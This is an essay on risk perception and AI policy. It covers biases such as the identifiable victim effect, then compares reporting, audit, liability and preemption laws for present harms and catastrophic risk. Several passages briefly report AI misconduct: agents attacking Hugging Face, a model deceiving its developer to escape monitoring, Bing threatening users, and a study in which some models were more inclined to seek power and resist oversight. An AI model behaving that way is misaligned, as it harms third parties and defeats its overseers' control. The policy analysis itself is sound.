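Olle Häggström appeals to intuition when he guesses what risks most people would refuse to take for a longer life. Many arguments on both sides of the wider dispute also rely on intuition, and each side can explain away the other's intuitions. For example, sympathy for a wrongly jailed grandmother may come partly from knowing her name and face, and fear of a machine takeover may come from films.

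### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Risk experts put cars first and nuclear power 20th, and their rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The other groups could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they considered more than deaths when they judged risk.

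In "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in Science, Slovic showed that people's views of 81 hazards varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel unable to control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those who bear the danger are not those who benefit. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, puzzling to scientists or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, while unfamiliarity mattered less.

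An AI takeover would score very high on both dimensions, so people might fear it more than its expected deaths warrant. But many documented harms share some of its features. For example, the parents whom the Dutch tax administration accused of fraud could not see or control the model that flagged them, and they gained nothing from it.

### Named victims

The identifiable victim effect would explain why one false arrest can move people more than a table of error rates. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, ran one of the best-known experiments on it. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others showed a photograph of a little girl with a short description of her. Half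 the participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were:

| | Letter with statistics | Letter about one girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

Learning about the inconsistency made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. Setting aside the effects of the lesson, which letter people received accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in donations.

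Later researchers have found a much smaller effect. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in helping. The largest experiments, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same results, saw signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and estimated the true correlation at about 0.002. They also repeated the experiment with the girl and the statistics, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failed replication. The choice of letter explained none of the variation, with a plausible range of up to 0.3 percent.

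*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, which found that identifying victims changed how people felt but not how much they gave. *Compassion Fade* (2014), which Västfjäll co-wrote, reported that one person with a face and a name typically evokes a stronger response than a group.

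These failures don't prove that names and faces never matter. Maier and colleagues asked about imaginary donations, and a photograph in a letter is a weaker stimulus than days of television coverage. After a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. Still, anyone who dismisses concern for Angela Lipps as a well-known bias is relying on an effect that researchers can't reliably reproduce.

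### Insensitivity to numbers

It is better established that people respond weakly to numbers. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Small and colleagues add that proportions move people more than totals, so ten deaths in a community of 200 cause more alarm than ten deaths among millions.

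People's insensitivity to the number of victims makes them likely to underrate both extinction and Australia's Robodebt scheme, since 433,000 false debts do not provoke 433,000 times as much anger as one. This insensitivity can shrink when people have a point of comparison. Moche and colleagues found that donors took more account of how many people needed help if they first said how much they would give to one person.

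In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people see extinction as different in kind from other disasters, using a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction also destroys humanity's future. In the basic version of the experiment, fewer than a quarter agreed with him.

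Other participants saw altered versions. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80 percent to everyone was the greater one:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

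Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of the disaster and overlook the long-term consequences. The version of the study about zebras supports this, since people presumably feel less for zebras and so think more about the species.

Whether the majority made a mistake depends on moral theory. If only people alive now count, the majority was right, because the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion of 8 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Longtermists can reply that many people changed their minds when reminded of the future, though half the British sample and three-fifths of the American one still did not agree with Parfit. The utopia version persuaded most people, but it asked them to assume that the future would be extremely good, which nobody knows.

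### Probability and memorable images

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock. As the chance rose from 1 percent to 99 percent, the typical amount rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Someone who reacts to human extinction in the same way will be about equally alarmed by a 0.4 percent risk and a 10 percent one. The same person may react to a false arrest without considering how often facial recognition searches lead to one.

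In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine probability and stakes. In their 2022 American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 percent. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, the median participant said 30 percent, which amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. In a Chinese sample, the median answers were 15 and 40 percent.

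Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower this threshold. They first asked some participants how likely an event that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it became the top priority. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but participants did not rank extinction any higher relative to health care, education and other current problems. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, and most passed the practice questions. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people without the training.

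People may give extinction risk low priority because they think governments could lower it only slightly, or that suffering people should come first, rather than because they reason badly about it. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine these beliefs closely. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, ahead of transport and car crashes.

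People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are no real examples of AI wiping out humanity, but there are many fictional ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but also make it seem like something from a superhero story. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had the opposite worry about the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. The academic said that their wonderful stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

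Adding detail to a disaster scenario can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group to estimate the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, about 3.1 percent against 2.2 percent, although every such earthquake flood is also a North American flood. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers found the same pattern when it asked about loss of control. A step-by-step story of an AI takeover could mislead readers in the same way.

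Vivid persuasion seems to shift estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50 to 70 percent. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. They may have learned something important or been swayed by a good speaker, and a survey taken the same evening can't distinguish the two.

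### Whether warnings of extinction lower concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tests the part of the distraction argument that concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

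Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened.

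The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
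| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Testing many hypotheses at once produces some false positives, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. People in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

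Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. Their experiments did not test the effect of years of such headlines, since participants read five and answered at once. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high score, whereas a legislator with time for one bill, or a funder with one grant to award, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and contrasts them with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is sensible advice, but the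 experiments could not establish it for institutions.

Institutions' actions in late 2023, after the first wave of publicity about extinction, give mixed evidence on whether such publicity draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as dangerous models. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI. But the British government's AI Safety Summit that month devoted three of its four roundtables on risk to dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one to harms to society. Nobody knows what any of these institutions would have done without the publicity.

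### Searches, messages and polls

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for rules on AI, studied worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low throughout, peaking when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" surged when newspapers covered the deaths of a Belgian man, of Megan Garcia's son, and of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the Raine case. In these data, a documented harm drew far more attention than extinction did, and interest in regulation rose with it. Search figures are volatile, though, and these end a year before Jacob Coxon's warning.

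In October 2025 the same team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality and mental health also did badly, so the public did not favour all present harms over future ones, only a few that people could imagine happening to their own families.

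Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak partly because people avoid reminders of death. That fits poorly with the intense interest in teenage suicides, and they concede that nobody has tested the explanation for AI. Their method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that a warning of extinction has no effect. They used three messages per theme, and a better-written warning might have scored higher.

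The September 2026 warnings reached far more people than any experiment, so they provided a larger, though uncontrolled, test of the distraction argument. A Quinnipiac University poll that month found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If fear of extinction displaced everyday worries, that share should have fallen. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

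Other polls show broad unease without separating its causes. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll in October. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more pessimists than optimists in each. In Pew's, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, but 37 percent took the middle option, which many people choose when a survey offers one. Answers also differ by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious.

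### Whether a bias discredits an intuition

Philosophers disagree about whether a psychological explanation of a moral intuition can discredit it. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have argued that some explanations do. If people feel a stronger duty to a victim because the victim is nearby or identifiable, and those things have no moral importance, the feeling deserves no weight. Hayden Wilkinson similarly cites jurors' insensitivity to tiny probabilities as a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism.

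Selim Berker replied to Greene and Singer in 2009 that their conclusion depends entirely on its moral premise. An experiment can show which feature people respond to, but not that the feature is morally irrelevant. If Johann Frick is right that a patient near death has a stronger claim than someone at slight risk, people who favour the patient are responding to a good reason, even if psychologists can describe the emotion that moves them. Slovic defended the public on similar grounds. People who dread a hazard care about control and fairness, which experts leave out when they only count deaths. Defenders of rights against imposed risk also think control and fairness are important.

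Berker's point seems right, but in some cases hardly anyone would dispute the moral premise. Adding detail to a description of a disaster cannot make the disaster more likely, so fear that grows with the detail is a mistake by anyone's standards. The girl in the photograph was in no more danger than other hungry children, so a donor who gave her more because of the picture would struggle to justify it. Frick's patient really is in more danger than the people he compares her with, so experiments about photographs don't count against her claim to help.

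People can know that a judgment is biased without knowing which way to correct it. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct price for a life, so they could not tell from their results whether people gave too much to the girl or too little to everyone else. Their participants became consistent by giving less, but they could equally have given more to the children described by statistics. Similarly, someone who realises that a film has shaped their fear of AI has a reason to check the forecasts, and someone who realises that one news story has shaped their anger about false arrests has a reason to check the error rates. The forecasts or error rates may turn out to be worse than they had imagined.

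## Laws and budgets that serve both aims, and those that set them against each other

Governments do not always have to choose between reducing documented harms and reducing catastrophic risk, because one law may do both. Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that the two problems have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, an American health system used a program to choose patients for extra care. The program used past spending to measure need, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. Another cause is that companies rush products to market and rarely face consequences for the harm they cause, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in 2023. A far more capable system built with the same methods and released in the same hurry could do far more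 damage.

Brauner and Chan suggest four measures that would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk: public oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. In *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of AI "alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) stress the conflicts between the two aims but agree that filtering training data and having outsiders test models can serve both. Häggström says that people who work on catastrophic risk hardly ever object to work on present harms.

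But harms with a common cause can need different remedies. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the health program's bias in 2019, worked with its maker to have it predict patients' health as well as their costs, which cut the bias by 84 percent. The same fix would not help anyone control a system that hides its aims. How far the remedies overlap therefore depends on what particular laws cover, which can be tested against three cases from 2024 to 2026: Angela Lipps's six months in jail, the death of Megan Garcia's son, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

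### Reporting and transparency

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, developers must publish a yearly account of how they manage risk and a report before each release, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law targets catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents.

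Neither law would have applied to Lipps, because face-matching software is not a frontier model. A chatbot user's suicide does not count as a critical safety incident, and sixty suicides over a year would not count as a catastrophe, because they would not come from a single incident.

It is harder to say whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under SB 53. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring is also reportable, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to provoke deception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm, though it left out deception.

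Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. They must also remind children every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 they will report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. ZwillGen (2025) describes the same division in other states, where some bills concern frontier models and others concern chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions. Since California passed both laws, legislators evidently can protect people from both kinds of harm, but a state that passes only one kind of law leaves the other harm unaddressed.

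The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A biased fraud-detection model and an attack on a power grid could both qualify. However, the duty to report such incidents falls partly on the makers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those systems.

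Reports are also of limited use if nobody outside government can read them. California's *SB 53* lets members of the public report critical safety incidents as well, but exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it also means researchers will see only what officials choose to summarise.

### Audits and whistleblowers

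An audit for bias is very different from an audit for dangerous abilities. To check a hiring program for bias, an auditor compares how often it recommends men and women, or Black and white applicants. To check whether a model could copy itself to other computers, an auditor puts it in a sealed test environment with the tools it would need and watches what it does. Jha and colleagues warn that the AI Act does not distinguish between the two kinds of audit, so a regulator who is mainly worried about discrimination might end up with audits for self-copying, or the reverse.

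Most laws that require audits cover either present harms or catastrophic risk. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there, they found published audits for only 18, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Both schemes need competent, independent auditors. California will set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a register could improve both kinds of audit.

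Whistleblower protection can serve both aims more easily, because widening it costs little. Employees who fear dismissal will usually stay silent, whether they know about a biased model or a dangerous one. Yet SB 53 protects only staff who disclose breaches of that law or dangers to the public that result from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer who found that a chatbot was encouraging children to harm themselves would have to rely on California's general employment law. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report any breach of the AI Act. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects California to depend on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's own suspicions to find violations, so narrow protection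 also weakens the duties on catastrophic risk.

### Liability

Liability looks like the best candidate for a law that serves both aims, because legislators can make developers pay for damage without predicting whether it will be a suicide or a cyberattack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would create consequences for developers who fail in their other duties, but warns that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

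Few of the laws and bills use liability this way. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The companion-chatbot law is tougher in this respect because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier models had moved away from liability and towards transparency after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. In Washington, Senator Cynthia Lummis went further and proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). The disclosures could help professionals judge a tool's reliability, but the protection would leave an injured client or patient with fewer people to sue.

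The European Commission abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Bereaved families could use it whether a chatbot or a large disaster caused the death. Parents wrongly flagged by a fraud model could not, unless the accusation had made them ill. Even a broad liability rule, like any duty to repair harm, deters a company less the further the possible damage exceeds its assets.

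### Why Europe postponed half its rules

The AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risk, so its timetable is a good test of whether a government can address both at once. Rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable ones, have applied since August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses were due a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those uses. These include the settings where AI has most often denied people jobs or led police to the wrong people. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for these uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The gap between the general-purpose rules and the rules for the listed uses grew from 12 months to 28.

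The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives three official reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by autumn 2026. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead, which at least tells victims and companies when the wait should end.

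Missing standards cannot fully explain the delay to the high-risk rules, because the Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models, and the rules for those models took effect on time with the help of a code of practice. The number of organisations covered probably matters more. Only a small group of companies makes the most capable models, and officials can talk to each of them, whereas the high-risk rules reach thousands of employers, banks and public bodies. The delay was also part of a campaign to cut red tape. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only bought time. Nothing in the official reasons suggests that the EU delayed protection for job applicants by 16 months to free staff for work on catastrophe.

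The same amendment shows that lawmakers can also act quickly on documented harms. It added a ban on AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, and on systems that foreseeably produce them because their makers did not take reasonable precautions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the amendment. The Act's original prohibitions, such as the ban on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, have applied since February 2025, before any of its rules for general-purpose models.

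### Trading state laws for federal ones

In the United States, the sharpest conflict has been over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how senators tried in June 2025 to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI during the next ten years. The measure would have blocked state action on both chatbots and frontier models, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

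A later draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws on the development of frontier models for three years and set federal rules for those models in return. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that state laws on companion chatbots would have survived, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois might not have. People worried about present harms would still have lost some state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced California's rules on disclosing training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws made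 it worse than nothing.

In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors the bill, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while states would generally keep control over how people deploy and use AI.

Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. To block a model, the government would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would have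 to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Child-safety and civil-rights laws would stay in force. After the criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

These drafts would mostly have removed state protections against catastrophe, which doesn't fit the common picture of frontier rules won at the expense of present victims. A parent in California could still have sued a chatbot company, but the state's frontier law would have lost much of its force in exchange for a federal one that, in Anthropic's version, may have been weaker. People on both sides of the dispute therefore had reasons to oppose the same text. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 shows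 a similar coalition supporting a bill. One of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic issues, and another, Encode, began in 2020 as a campaign against a risk-scoring algorithm in the state's courts.

By December three bills had abandoned the trade altogether, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

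| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

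The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have relied on that rule. The rule would do less for Lipps, whom police arrested after a match from a different kind of software, or for Garcia's son, who used the product and so was probably not a third party. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, which is too late for much of what it is meant to prevent if the shortest forecasts are right. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

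### Thresholds, open models and monitoring

Frontier AI laws usually apply above a threshold of computing power. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The threshold is easy to check and spares small firms. It also excludes nearly every system behind the best-documented harms, since fraud scoring and face matching need a tiny fraction of that computing power and Robodebt needed almost none. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because it would cover thousands of harmless models before it reached a formula as simple as Robodebt's. Laws on documented harm need to be based on how a system is used, as the EU's high-risk rules are. The threshold may also miss catastrophic risks if developers find ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing power.

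Limits on open models, whose files anyone can download and run, divide people differently. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it once someone finds a way to make it help with a biological weapon. But researchers can examine an open model for bias without the company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records elsewhere. Many critics of extinction warnings also fear that restrictions would entrench the largest companies. Yet makers of "nudification" apps have relied on open image models, so people who care only about documented harms also have a reason to want limits. Under the EU's new ban, which corrective steps are reasonable depends on how a developer released its system, which leaves room for open releases without excusing careless ones.

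Monitoring can reduce privacy, and how much depends on what officials watch. Brauner and Chan want governments to know who is using very large amounts of computing power and why, which concerns a few data centres and reveals little about ordinary people. Scanning conversations for plans to build weapons is much more intrusive. Suppose a company scans a billion conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Its staff, or the police, would have to consider 10,000 innocent people every day, and some of them might be falsely accused, a harm that critics of present-day AI already complain about. The same scanning could find a teenager in danger, so this conflict is as much about privacy and safety as about present and future. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect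 for their privacy.

Privacy can also get in the way of fairness, because a company cannot easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity. The EU's amendment therefore allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. After the Dutch scandal, in which officials used nationality to decide whom to suspect, people may reasonably be nervous about giving institutions such data even for a good purpose.

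### What governments and funders spend

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and its early plans included studying their effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would study crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The change removed one kind of documented harm from the institute's work and gave others more prominence. In June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also with an emphasis on national security.

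The British institute has had about £66 million a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across all of British life, has had about £17 million. AI is a small part of the commission's work, so the government was spending far less on tackling discrimination by AI than on testing frontier models. This comparison leaves out the data protection regulator and the courts, which also deal with biased software. Still, it is hard to defend the gap by saying that the government didn't have to choose between the two, because ministers explicitly dropped bias from the institute's work without giving the commission more money to take it up.

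Charitable money is divided more evenly than either side tends to suggest. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on areas such as democracy, work, education and the arts. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, spent roughly $64 million on AI safety in 2024. The categories don't match exactly and both fields have other donors, but nothing in these figures suggests that all the money goes to preventing extinction.

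Brauner and Chan's proposal to rebalance spending draws on a much larger pool, the money companies spend on making AI more capable. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of investment would raise $100 million, as much as Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. This money could pay for both kinds of work without taking funds from either. A government that cannot pass such a levy still has to divide its existing budget between them. Limited budgets also constrain the new bills, because a requirement to have models tested does little if the responsible agency can't keep up with releases.

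### When training aims conflict

The two aims can also conflict when developers train a single model. Jha and colleagues give the example of reducing "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. This would reduce misinformation, but it would also make the model more competent, which worries people who fear that a capable system could deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues pose this as a question for experiments, and nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

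In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a related conflict by training language models on different sets of principles, including one for a virtuous, independent agent and one for an agent subordinate to human authority. The subordinate models were the least inclined to behave in ways that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power or resisting oversight, but they were the easiest to misuse for harassment, misinformation and illegal acts. The virtuous models were harder to misuse but more inclined to the dangerous behaviours. The smallest model was far less capable than today's best, and developers can mix principles instead of choosing one set. The misuse tests included help with weapons, so an obedient model could also lead to a catastrophe by assisting the wrong person.

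### Effects of each instrument

The table gives the likely effect of each measure, as written, on the two aims.

| Instrument | Documented harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, SB 53 and RAISE | Almost none | Helps, but may miss near misses that injure nobody |
| Incident reporting, EU | Helps once the high-risk rules apply | Helps |
| Outside audits | Help if they test for bias and errors in use | Help if they test for dangerous abilities |
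| Whistleblower protection | Helps in the EU, little under SB 53 | Helps |
| Liability | Helps where victims can sue | Helps with smaller accidents, less with disasters too large to pay for |
| Companion-chatbot rules | Help | Almost none |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | Harms | Almost none |
| Federal override of state frontier laws | Small loss | Depends on whether the federal rules are stronger |
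| Computing thresholds | Leave out most harmful systems | Help while danger tracks computing power |
| Limits on open models | Mixed | Help against misuse, but hinder outside research |
| Scanning private conversations | Mixed, with a cost to privacy | May help against weapons and attacks |
| Moving a fixed budget to frontier testing | Harms | Helps if the tests lead to action |

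## How climate, public health and nuclear policy have weighed chronic harm against disaster

Governments were dividing limited budgets between continuing harm and possible disaster long before AI. Climate, health and nuclear officials have each used rules for doing so, and some of those rules are old enough that we can see how they worked.

### A tail that can outweigh everything else

Economists usually judge climate policy by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage those cuts are expected to prevent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that rare, extreme outcomes can dominate this comparison if the probability distribution has a fat tail. In such a distribution, the chance of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

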